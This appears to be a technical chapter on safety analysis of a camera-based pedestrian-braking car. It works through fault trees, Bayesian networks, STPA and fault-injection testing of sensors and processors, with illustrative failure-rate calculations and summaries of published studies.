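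Engineers can assign probabilities to the events in a fault tree. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation of this kind for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and the agency relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods.

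### Putting insufficiencies beside faults

A single fault tree for a whole car is hard to draw and even harder to maintain. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes component fault trees, which give each component its own small tree. In each tree, a basic event is a failure that begins inside the component, an input failure mode is one that arrives from another component, and an output failure mode is one that the component passes on. Engineers build the tree for the whole system by connecting outputs to inputs.

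Classic fault trees were designed to model component failures. In *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)*, Zeller (2022) added "deficiencies", each of which combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. In the braking car, the network's insufficiency might be that it was trained on too few images of half-hidden people, and the triggering condition might be a half-hidden person stepping into the road. The tree includes this deficiency alongside the flipped memory bit and the fogged lens, and the same gates connect all three to the top event.

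In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023), Zeller applied the method to the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle built at Siemens. The rover uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and separate sensors measure the distance to obstacles. Software combines the two sources and can brake the rover against its driver's commands. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. It used one tree element for each physical component, from the actuators back to the sensors. These elements were part of the rover's design model, which helped keep the analysis consistent with the design.

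The analysts then looked for minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic events that result in the top event. If a cut set contains only one event, that event alone can cause the hazard. Zeller concluded that the method was feasible, and that different experts could build separate elements and join them later. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one toy vehicle and includes no comparison to show whether the trees exposed hazards that another method would have missed. The analysis was also only qualitative, because there was no accepted way to assign a probability to a deficiency.

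### A fault tree with numbers

The tree for the braking car uses illustrative rates per hour of driving. Each rate counts only events that coincide with a pedestrian for whom the car must brake, which happens once in 50 hours. An OR gate joins three branches. The camera branch requires both an obstruction and a monitor that fails to detect it, and the processor branch requires both a corrupted computation and a self-check that fails to detect it. The network branch requires only that the network miss the pedestrian, because nothing in this tree checks the network.

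| Branch | Event | Rate per hour | Undetected | Contribution per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | An obstruction hides the pedestrian | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 71% |
| Network | The network misses the pedestrian on a valid frame | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | No check | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 29% |
| Processor | A corrupted computation loses the pedestrian | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% |
| Total | | | | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | |

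The AND gates multiply their inputs, so the camera contributes 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The OR gate adds the branches and subtracts their overlap, which gives f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for two independent branches with probabilities f₁ and f₂. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) uses this formula for faults spreading through driving software. Here the overlap between camera and network is about 10⁻¹¹, small enough to ignore, and the total is about one failure in 143,000 hours.

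Retraining the network to halve its miss rate would lower the total by only 14 per cent, whereas halving the share of obstructions that the monitor misses, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, would lower it by 36 per cent.

The tree also shows that this design fails to meet one of its claims. At one encounter in 50 hours, the network is at its limit of 10 misses in 100,000 encounters, and the processor is at half its limit of 0.1. But the camera branch comes to 25 unreported obstructions in 100,000 encounters, against a limit of 2. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to miss no more than 0.4 per cent of obstructions. The total would then fall to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The network would account for 83 per cent of it, so retraining would become the better use of effort.

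This analysis depends on the rates. VDA notes that software, unlike hardware, has no reliable failure probabilities, so a numerical estimate is usually impossible. Engineers can at least count a network's misses in tests, but to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 in 100,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. On the road, that would take 1.5 million hours. If the true miss rate is more than 2.5 times the estimate, the network becomes the largest branch, ahead of the camera. Engineers have to get the detection figures for the camera and the processor from fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults in tests.

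Any branch missing from the tree adds zero to the total. This tree leaves out the tracker, the brakes and the image-processing software, so the total would not account for a software update with the wrong brightness scale.

### When one cause reaches two branches

The multiplication in the camera branch assumes that the monitor misses 5 per cent of obstructions, whatever their cause. Suppose the monitor runs on the same processor as the network, in an enclosure that overheats during 1 per cent of driving time. Heat adds noise to the camera's image, and noise heavy enough to hide a pedestrian counts as an obstruction. Heat also slows the processor, which then skips some of the monitor's checks, so the monitor misses 50 per cent of obstructions when the enclosure is hot, compared with 5 per cent when it is cool.

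Averaged over driving time, the monitor's miss rate is 5.45 per cent, which looks harmless. But suppose half of all obstructions occur in the heat. The unreported obstructions then come to

(0.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.50) + (0.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05) = 2.75 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

about five times what the average suggests. The car's total rises to 2.95 × 10⁻⁵, although neither the overall obstruction rate nor the network has changed.

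Common cause analysis is a search for such links. VDA's guide recommends working through scenarios such as a power failure, a faulty communication bus or a shared sensor that supplies wrong data. The search should extend to development tools, since one faulty compiler can affect several functions at once. Shared causes can also include conditions that are not faults. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists an analysis of common triggering conditions among the methods in ISO 21448. For the braking car, these conditions would include low sun.

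If heat always disabled both parts, engineers could add it to the fault tree as a single event that causes both failures. Heat is harder to represent with AND and OR gates when it only makes those failures more likely.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a neural network despite its name, represents such partial influences. It is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a table of probabilities for every combination of the quantities that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from cause to effect. For the car, one arrow would run from heat to obstruction and another from heat to the monitor's misses:

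P(heat, obstruction, miss) = P(heat) × P(obstruction | heat) × P(miss | heat).

Engineers can also use the network in reverse. Of the 2.75 × 10⁻⁵ unreported obstructions per hour, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ occur when the enclosure is hot. If a car fails to report an obstruction, there is therefore a 91 per cent probability that its enclosure was hot, although enclosures are hot only 1 per cent of the time.

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with a fault tree, using an invented perception system with two sensors. Dense traffic impairs the second sensor directly and also hides objects from the first. The fault tree treats dense traffic and hidden objects as independent. The Bayesian network connects them, which raises the Birnbaum importance of hidden objects (their effect on the chance of a missed detection)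 by about 30 per cent.

Another example from Gansch and colleagues, which uses invented numbers, shows how a correlation can lead engineers to the wrong repair. A detector misses 4.8 per cent of objects in bright light and 5.5 per cent overall, but bright light is most common in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. Setting the light to bright without changing the weather raises the miss rate to 5.9 per cent. An engineer who relied on the correlation might add a preprocessing step that brightened every image, which would raise the overall miss rate to 5.66 per cent, whereas a shift towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39. Gansch and colleagues leave validation on a real system to future work. An engineer also still has to decide which variable causes which, because the correlation is the same in both directions.

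In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian network to assess safety while the system runs. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader at short distances, in which a neural network reads speed-limit signs. SafeML, a statistical monitor, compares the colours in each image with those in the training images of the sign that the neural network reports. If a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, SafeML flags the image as unfamiliar. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements to calculate the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

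When SafeML raised its flag, the probability of a critical ML failure was 54.08 per cent, although speed, distance and measurement quality were all acceptable. In a similar case without the flag, the probability was 4.07 per cent, and "fully safe" was the most probable state. Without SafeML, the system could misread a sign and still report that a speeding vehicle was safe. However, SafeML also raised the flag for two signs that the network had read correctly, and it sometimes failed to flag signs that the network had misread.

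Arshadizadeh and colleagues want the system to distinguish a misclassification from a sensor error, but the experiments do not establish that it can. One misread image was dark and partly obscured. A failing camera could produce such an image, and so could a badly lit sign. The Bayesian network checks the distance sensors but has no separate entry for the camera's condition, so it would count both cases as failures of machine learning. For the braking car, engineers would have to add the checks from the input contract as separate evidence. (Diagnostic graphs, which identify faulty components from the results of many such checks, are built for this purpose.)

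### Accidents in which nothing is broken

Fault trees and Bayesian networks both begin with a list of things that can go wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that this approach overlooks a class of accidents. They write that traditional methods assume that components behave the same alone as they do together and that no feedback loops connect them. In systems with a lot of software, an accident can come from an interaction between components that all meet their requirements.

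*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed. The landing legs unfolded as planned, and sensors in the footpads registered a vibration that was within the design limits. The sensors sent a brief signal to the computer, as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified for a touchdown. The lander was still 40 metres up and hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced false signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements.

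The missing requirement was itself a defect. ISO 21448 calls it an insufficiency of specification, and Zeller's fault trees have a place for those. But this helps only after somebody has noticed the gap, and an engineer who checks how each part could fail has little reason to consider a sensor that works.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, starts from commands instead of failures. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to the braking car, using invented causes that don't require a broken part.

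| Unsafe control action | Possible cause with every component working |
|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a pedestrian | The pedestrian walks behind a row of posts and is never visible in three successive frames |
| The car brakes when braking is dangerous | A person at the kerb takes one step forward while a lorry follows closely behind |
| The car brakes too late | The controller assumes dry-road braking on a wet road |
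| The car stops braking too soon | The nose of the car dips and the pedestrian seems farther away |

The dipping nose creates a feedback loop. As in the calibration example, the tracker works from the angle of the pedestrian's feet below the horizon, which is 5.33 degrees at 15 metres. If hard braking tilts the car forward by, say, 1 degree, the feet appear only 4.33 degrees below the assumed horizon, and the distance estimate rises from 15 metres to 1.4 / tan(4.33°), or about 18.5 metres. A controller designed to brake no harder than necessary eases off, the nose rises, the estimate drops and the controller brakes again. Each cycle lengthens the stopping distance. The network's boxes are correct throughout, and the calibration check is too slow to react.

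For each unsafe control action, engineers look for scenarios that could lead to it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides these into cases where the controller issues an unsafe command and cases where the system does not properly carry out a command. STPA therefore also covers ordinary faults, such as a fogged lens that can lead to an unsafe command or worn brake pads that can keep a vehicle from properly carrying out a safe one.

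Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence, so the claim needs independent support. STPA also provides no rates. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so it cannot show that the camera contributes 71 per cent of the risk and the processor 0.1 per cent. According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends using STPA with cause trees, an adapted form of fault tree. That combination makes sense for the braking car. Once STPA has identified the dipping nose, engineers can add it to the tree as a specification insufficiency triggered by hard braking and estimate its rate from repeated stops on a test track.

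## Testing how sensor faults change the network's output

The fault tree for the braking car assumes that an obstruction on the camera hides a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. To estimate such a figure, engineers have to know how often smears of various sizes occur on cars in service, and how often the network loses a pedestrian because of them. Suppose smears over 5 to 10 per cent of the view are present in 4 per cent of encounters, and the network then loses 2.5 per cent of pedestrians. Larger smears are present in 1 per cent of encounters, and the network then loses 40 per cent. The share of encounters in which a smear hides the pedestrian is

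0.04 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.005,

or one in 200. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is once in 10,000 hours.

Data from cars in service show how common the smears are. Engineers measure the loss rates by fault injection, in which they add a fault to sensor data and compare the network's output with its output on the unaltered data.

### The main sensor faults

The braking car has only a camera. Many automated vehicles also carry a lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The table lists the main faults and limits of both sensors.

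| Fault or limit | Physical cause | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Mud, dust, ice or insects on the outer glass | A dark or blurred patch that stays in one place |
| Condensation | Moisture settles on the glass when the air outside cools sharply | Halos, blur and low contrast |
| Dead pixels | Single cells on the camera chip stop responding | Fixed black or bright dots |
| Over- or underexposure | A faulty shutter or iris, or a tunnel exit before the automatic exposure adapts | White or black areas without detail |
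| Glare | Light from a low sun or headlights scatters and reflects inside the lens | A bright bloom, sometimes with coloured spots along a line |
| Miscalibration | A knock, vibration or heat shifts the sensor or its optics | A normal-looking picture with objects in the wrong place |
| Dropped or late frames | Lost data packets, a crashed driver program or wrong time stamps | A missing, frozen or outdated picture |
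| Lost lidar returns | Fog or spray weakens and scatters the laser pulses | Fewer distant points and false points near the car |

Miscalibration and late frames are hard to notice because each frame can look normal by itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. It places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental effects under ISO 21448.

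Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and on the way back. In the fault injection software that Possenti and colleagues published, the strength of a return from distance r is multiplied by exp(−2σr), where σ describes the density of the fog and 3.912/σ is the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, a return from a pedestrian 25 metres away has 14 per cent of the strength it would have in clear air, and a return from 50 metres has 2 per cent. Possenti and colleagues use the formula to grade the severity of fog, not to predict how far a particular lidar can see.

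### Running the same scenes twice

A test starts with a fault model, which is a rule for turning clean sensor data into faulty data. For raindrops on a lens, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, draw random streaks across the image and change every pixel under a streak:

new pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × random noise,

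where t is the transparency of the streak.

Engineers then set the severity, ideally in physical units they can compare with field or laboratory measurements. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for camera-based navigation, calculates motion blur from the camera's speed and exposure time. At 50 km/h, the braking car moves 0.28 metres during a 20-millisecond exposure. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side smears over nearly 6 pixels, twice the input contract's limit. At 25 metres, the smear is less than 1 pixel.

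The test result also depends on where engineers add the fault. Possenti and colleagues alter finished images so that their software works with public datasets. In a car, however, the camera's software may repair dead pixels before the frame reaches the network, and a test on finished images skips that repair. Engineers testing the braking car should therefore add dead pixels to the raw frame.

A simulated smear must also stay in the same place in the image from frame to frame, because a real smear moves with the camera and can hide the same pedestrian in many successive frames. If the software drew a new random smear for each frame, the misses would be nearly independent, and long runs of them would be much rarer than with a real smear.

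Next, engineers run the same recorded encounters with and without the fault. Suppose the network finds the pedestrian in all 2,000 clean recordings and in 1,950 of the smeared ones. The smear caused the 50 misses, because the streets, pedestrians, light and network weights were identical in both runs. Comparing cars that happened to have clean or dirty lenses would be less reliable. Lenses may be dirtiest in winter, when it is also darker, so the results would mix the effects of dirt and darkness.

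Comparing a clean run with a faulty one can't isolate the fault's effect if the system's output also varies without a fault. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested a driving network that chooses its path partly at random, so they ran every clean scene twice. The difference between the two clean runs shows how much variation to expect without a fault.

Engineers count missed pedestrians and record changes in scores and box positions at the network's output. They also record whether and when the car brakes. Recorded sensor data is enough for the first measurement, but the second needs a simulator or a real car because braking changes every later image. Tian and colleagues count a safety violation in the simulator only if the fault-free car completed the same scenario without one. This rule excludes scenarios that the car would have failed anyway, though a single fault-free run cannot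 rule out that the two runs differed by chance.

### Why the test does not assign responsibility

The paired test shows that the smear caused the 50 missed detections, but not whether the camera should have been clean or the network should have detected the pedestrians despite the smear. A second network might detect 45 of those pedestrians in the same smeared frames. It would be more robust than the first, but the carmaker may never have required either network to handle smears of that size.

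Even if changing the network can correct an error, the network may not be responsible for it. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for Zoox that combines cameras, lidars and radars. A conventional version got significantly worse when the data from one type of sensor arrived late. They trained another version with simulated delays and gave it the age of each lidar and radar point relative to the camera image, and it performed consistently well. Retraining can thus compensate for a slow communication link without fixing the link. Responsibility depends on whether the faulty frames were within the limits of the input contract.

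### Experiments with faulty cameras

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) carried out an early systematic study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They listed the failure modes of a camera's lens, body, colour filter, chip and image processor, then wrote software that reproduced many of them in 130 settings. They applied every setting to 480 street images for four single-camera detectors and to 500 for two stereo detectors, which use a pair of cameras. They measured average precision for cars on a scale from 0 to 100, and the detectors scored between 86 and 90 on clean images.

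Even 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points. The effect of rain depended on the pattern of drops. With the mildest of five patterns, the single-camera detectors scored almost as well as they did on clean images, but with the worst they scored only 21 to 41. The average over the five patterns, which was between 67 and 74, represents neither the mildest pattern nor the worst.

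The measured damage also depended on the choice of score. When one of the two stereo cameras produced coloured fringes around objects, one detector's score fell from 90 to 58 for flat boxes in the image and from 71 to 1 for boxes in three-dimensional space. A test that counted only flat boxes would have missed most of the damage, which matters because a braking system needs the distance to a pedestrian as well as their outline.

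Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 of the settings into a simulated car that steered and braked from a single camera. They made 150 runs for each condition, including clean images, for a total of 2,700. The car had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint stripes across the picture, differences too small to mean much. The worst results came from black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens. The result for the scratched lens is surprising because the detectors tested separately had tolerated most scratches well. The two experiments used different networks and image sizes, so they are only loosely comparable, but the result is a reason not to judge a fault harmless from detection scores alone.

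Neither experiment controlled where the fault appeared relative to the object that mattered. Guo and Song controlled this in 691 recorded scenes, each with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. They placed equally severe simulated glare or lens dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. They tested three networks that plan a path from camera images and text, one of them on 134 of the scenes.

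Dirt changed the planned path only when it hid the road user. Two of the networks then kept their speed or accelerated, and one of the two produced paths that led to more collisions. The third network slowed down, but its paths led to more collisions in fog, which lowered the contrast of the whole view. Sudden faults that left the earlier frames clean had little effect on safety.

These results show that an input contract is too weak if it limits only how much of the view a smear may cover. A pedestrian 25 metres ahead fills well under 1 per cent of the image, so an opaque smear can hide them completely and still meet a 5 per cent limit. The contract needs a stricter limit for the part of the image where pedestrians appear.

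### Lidar faults and late data

Tian and colleagues tested Apollo, a Baidu driving system that combines cameras with a lidar. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and ran 100 simulated scenarios for each. Safety violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination. The table gives the average number of violations over ten repetitions of the experiment.

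| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Water or dirt on the outer surface | 0.2 (mist) to 24.9 (mud) | 85.8 |

Apollo relies on the lidar for the positions of obstacles, so tilting the lidar makes those positions wrong. A tilted camera does little harm because the lidar still supplies the distances. The braking car has no lidar, so we cannot assume it has the same tolerance for a tilted camera.

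A search algorithm adjusted each fault to make it as dangerous as possible, so these numbers are not failure rates for the road. Random settings produced fewer violations. The table shows that adding a second sensor can protect against faults in one sensor while leaving the car exposed to faults in the other. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) likewise describes a substantial loss of performance in methods that combine camera and lidar when data from either is missing or corrupted.

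Late sensor data can be as harmful as bad data. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed one sensor relative to another. A lidar delay of one frame reduced three-dimensional detectors' average precision by up to 88.5 per cent, and a camera delay of three frames reduced a tracker's accuracy by 73 per cent. In *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a half-second gap between frames reduced a detector's performance by 14.8 per cent. The systems and measures differ, but the much smaller loss suggests that misalignment between sensors may do more damage than a low frame rate. Tests for late frames should therefore include cases in which only one sensor is late.

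### From network scores to driving

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how simulated faults and other distortions in sensor data affected a Volkswagen Passat's driving software. They applied 41 changes to camera images and 31 to lidar data, first in recordings, then on the car's own computers, and finally in live sensor data while the car drove itself along a city street. A neural network steered the car in the camera tests, but the lidar tests used conventional software that groups lidar points into obstacles.

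Some camera changes caused only small average errors on recordings but made the real car leave its lane or collide. One reason is that a wrong steering command changes what the camera sees next on a real drive, but doesn't change the later images in a recording. The lidar changes reduced the number of detected objects fairly consistently, but the size of the reduction poorly predicted whether the car failed.

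Tests on recorded drives can miss even extreme sensor faults if they use the wrong measure. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving networks, cites earlier findings that some planners barely lost performance on a popular set of recordings when their cameras were blanked. A simple network given only the car's own motion performed as well as they did. A planner can therefore score well on similarity to the human driver's path while hardly using its cameras. For the braking car, engineers should use scenes where driving on would cause a collision and score whether the car brakes for the pedestrian.

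### How closely simulated faults match real ones

The paired test isolates the effect of the simulated fault. Whether a real fault would have the same effect depends on the fault. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared many networks that label every pixel of a street image. They used clear images with artificial corruptions added and real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

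Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the scores on artificial and real images had a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for altered brightness compared with real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

Even a high correlation has limited use in a safety case. Networks that do well on artificial snow would tend to do well on real snow, which helps a carmaker choose between networks. But the correlation could be perfect even if every network missed ten times as many pedestrians in real snow. Tests on artificial snow can support a claim about the miss rate in real snow only if the two rates agree. Agreement on single images is also weaker evidence for a system that carries information from one image to the next, such as the car's tracker. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study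 of camera-based mapping and navigation, points out that an error in one image can alter later position estimates and the map.

Fog is difficult to simulate for lidar as well. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that there is no established standard for simulating it, and that one of the simpler models reproduces measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset recorded in fog, notes that common models assume the same fog along every laser ray, so they cannot represent a patch of fog in front of one object. They would presumably have the same difficulty with a cloud of spray behind a lorry.

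Researchers have begun to base rain simulations on measurements. *GSRAIN* (2026) uses measured rainfall to set the size, speed and number of drops for each intensity. As the rain increased, one detector's confidence score for a truck fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and at 8.5 millimetres an hour it misclassified the truck as a car. A simulated car also collided in rain of 8.5 and 12 millimetres an hour when another vehicle cut in. If those results held for the braking car, its rain limit of 10 millimetres an hour would be too high.

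Artificial rain on a test track needs the same scrutiny, because sprinklers can match the intensity of natural rain without matching its drop sizes. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) compares the drops between the sensor and the target with those in natural rain. It also checks whether the perception system responds to the artificial rain as it does to natural rain.

Tian and colleagues tested whether some of their simulated violations recurred on a real car running Apollo. They selected ten violations for each of five faults and repeated the selection five times. To imitate the faults, they put paper and confetti on the lens and shone a powerful torch at the sensors, and they used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60 per cent of the violations recurred with a partly covered lens, about 80 per cent with a tilted or displaced lidar and 92 per cent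 with strong light on both sensors. The results support the simulation of how the vehicle responds to a fault, but they provide little evidence on whether the simulated mud looks like real mud.

Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate their severity levels against damaged or dirty sensors, and they advise readers to treat results from their software as "sensitivity evidence" rather than safety figures. If real smears of the larger kind hid the pedestrian in 80 per cent of encounters instead of the simulated 40, the obstruction rate in the fault tree would rise from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the car's total failure rate would rise by more than half, from 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

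The carmaker can check the simulated smear with two identical cameras mounted side by side. Engineers put road dirt on one lens and drive towards a dummy, so that both cameras record nearly the same scene in the same light. They then add a simulated smear of the same size and position to the clean camera's frames. If the network misses the dummy about as often with the simulated smear as with the real one, the engineers can use the simulated miss rate for that kind of dirt.

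## Testing how processor and software-stack faults change the network's output

Even with a clean lens and a sharp frame, the braking car can fail to detect a pedestrian if its processor computes something other than what the verified network specifies. The fault tree assumes that corrupted computations cause the car to fail to detect a pedestrian once in 10 million hours, and that a self-check misses a tenth of these errors. Engineers can test the first figure with fault injection and records of processors in service. The second figure is harder to defend because the self-tests used in data centres have missed far more than a tenth of defective processors.

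### What can go wrong after the frame arrives

A transient bit flip turns a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the hardware. A voltage dip or a particle from space can cause one. A flip in an intermediate value spoils one frame and delays the tracker by at most a tenth of a second, but a flip in a stored weight affects every frame until the processor reloads the weights.

A permanent defect, such as a wire that always carries a 0, comes from manufacturing or wear. The wire changes a result only when it should have carried a 1, so a defective chip can compute correctly most of the time.

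Either kind of fault may have no effect, crash the program or cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result that triggers no alarm. A crash is easy to detect, but the car cannot detect objects around it while the processor restarts. At 50 km/h, it travels 28 metres during a two-second restart.

A correct result can also arrive too late. Suppose the network needs 30 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 33. If heat slows the processor to 36 milliseconds per frame, each frame waits almost 3 milliseconds longer than the one before. Suppose also that frames were 40 milliseconds old when the network started processing them. Unless the software discards old frames, their age at that point will exceed the input contract's limit of 100 milliseconds in less than a second. Defects can slow a chip too. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defective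 graphics processor (GPU) that took 50 times as long as normal over one type of calculation and got every result wrong.

The software that prepares the network for the processor can change its output even when nothing is broken. Computers round sums, so the order of addition matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A compiler that reorders a long sum can change the result slightly. Quantisation, which replaces fractional numbers with small integers to save time and energy, adds larger rounding errors and cuts off values outside the chosen range. These differences, unlike a flipped bit, are present in every car that runs the same software.

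### The size of one flipped bit

The 32-bit floating-point format stores a number as a sign bit s, an eight-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction f:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2²³).

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, making it 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

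The format's largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so multiplying the corrupted weight by 3 gives infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number" (NaN), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the car's filter keeps boxes that score at least 0.5, it drops a box with a NaN score, but if it removes boxes that score below 0.5, it keeps that box. The same bit flip could therefore make the car miss a pedestrian or detect one that isn't there, depending on how the filter is written.

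Storing weights as eight-bit integers limits the damage from a flipped bit. If the integers from −127 to 127 represent weights from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008 and 64 represents about 0.5. Flipping the top bit moves the value by 128 steps, from 64 to −64, so the weight becomes about −0.5. This is a serious error for one weight, but it cannot overwhelm all the others as a weight of 10³⁸ can.

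### Three levels of fault injection

Engineers can inject such faults at three levels.

| Where the fault goes in | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the software model, such as weights | Which layers and bits matter most | How often a real circuit fault would produce that change; most crashes |
| Instructions running on a GPU | Crashes, wrong memory addresses and wrong results on a real chip | Faults in circuits that instructions cannot reach, such as the scheduler |
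| Circuits in a hardware simulation | How one fault spreads through the chip, including its control signals | Whole large networks in reasonable time; chips whose design is secret |

In 2017, Guanpeng Li and colleagues studied how number formats, bit positions, layers and data reuse affect the spread of errors in neural networks, according to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Later studies have examined the same factors on newer chips and much larger networks.

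Two studies simulated the circuits of systolic arrays, grids of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) ran each image once without a fault and then repeatedly with one bit flipped in a random register at a random moment. The array used 8-bit inputs and weights but summed their products in 32-bit accumulators. Flips in the accumulators changed the predicted class in up to about 25 per cent of trials for a simple network that read handwritten digits. The figure was 2.5 per cent for LeNet, a more elaborate network, on the same digits, and 30 per cent for LeNet on small colour photographs. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the class. The accumulators are more vulnerable because they hold larger numbers for longer.

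LeNet classified 98.6 per cent of the digits correctly but only 70.8 per cent of the photographs. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that a smaller error is enough to change a less certain prediction. If this is also true of the braking car, a hardware fault is most likely to make the network miss pedestrians that it would otherwise only just detect, and a test on easy images would understate the risk.

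In *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), simulating a whole chip's circuits took 76 minutes for the first layer of one network, while simulating only the array took 6 seconds. To save more time, Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the small part of the calculation that contained the fault and ran the rest as ordinary software. This let them inject nearly 42 million faults into ten 8-bit image classifiers. On average, 0.55 per cent of circuit faults changed the predicted class, compared with 2.98 per cent of faults injected into software values. Many circuit faults have no effect on the array's output, for example when the hardware multiplies a corrupted weight by zero.

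The two methods also rank networks differently, so the software figure cannot simply be treated as a cautious upper limit. With software injection, the classifier DeiT-T looked almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 (9.95 against 2.67 per cent), but in the circuit simulation it was slightly less vulnerable (0.91 against 1.00). Software injection also leaves out control signals, and one wrong control bit in the array can corrupt a unit and every unit below it in the same column.

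Chai and colleagues ran six language models on an Nvidia A100 GPU and injected faults by flipping bits in the registers that instructions used. With one fault per run, 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or gave a different output, and with eight faults, 85.6 per cent did. If the faults acted independently, the second figure would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9 per cent, so there is little sign that they made each other worse.

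Flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in 23.4 per cent of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent for Llama 3.2. In one case, a value of 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the low-order bits changed the output in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, but they crashed the program in about 17 per cent, often because the corrupted number was a memory address. A test that alters only weights would miss those crashes, which the car's safety case should count as lost processing time.

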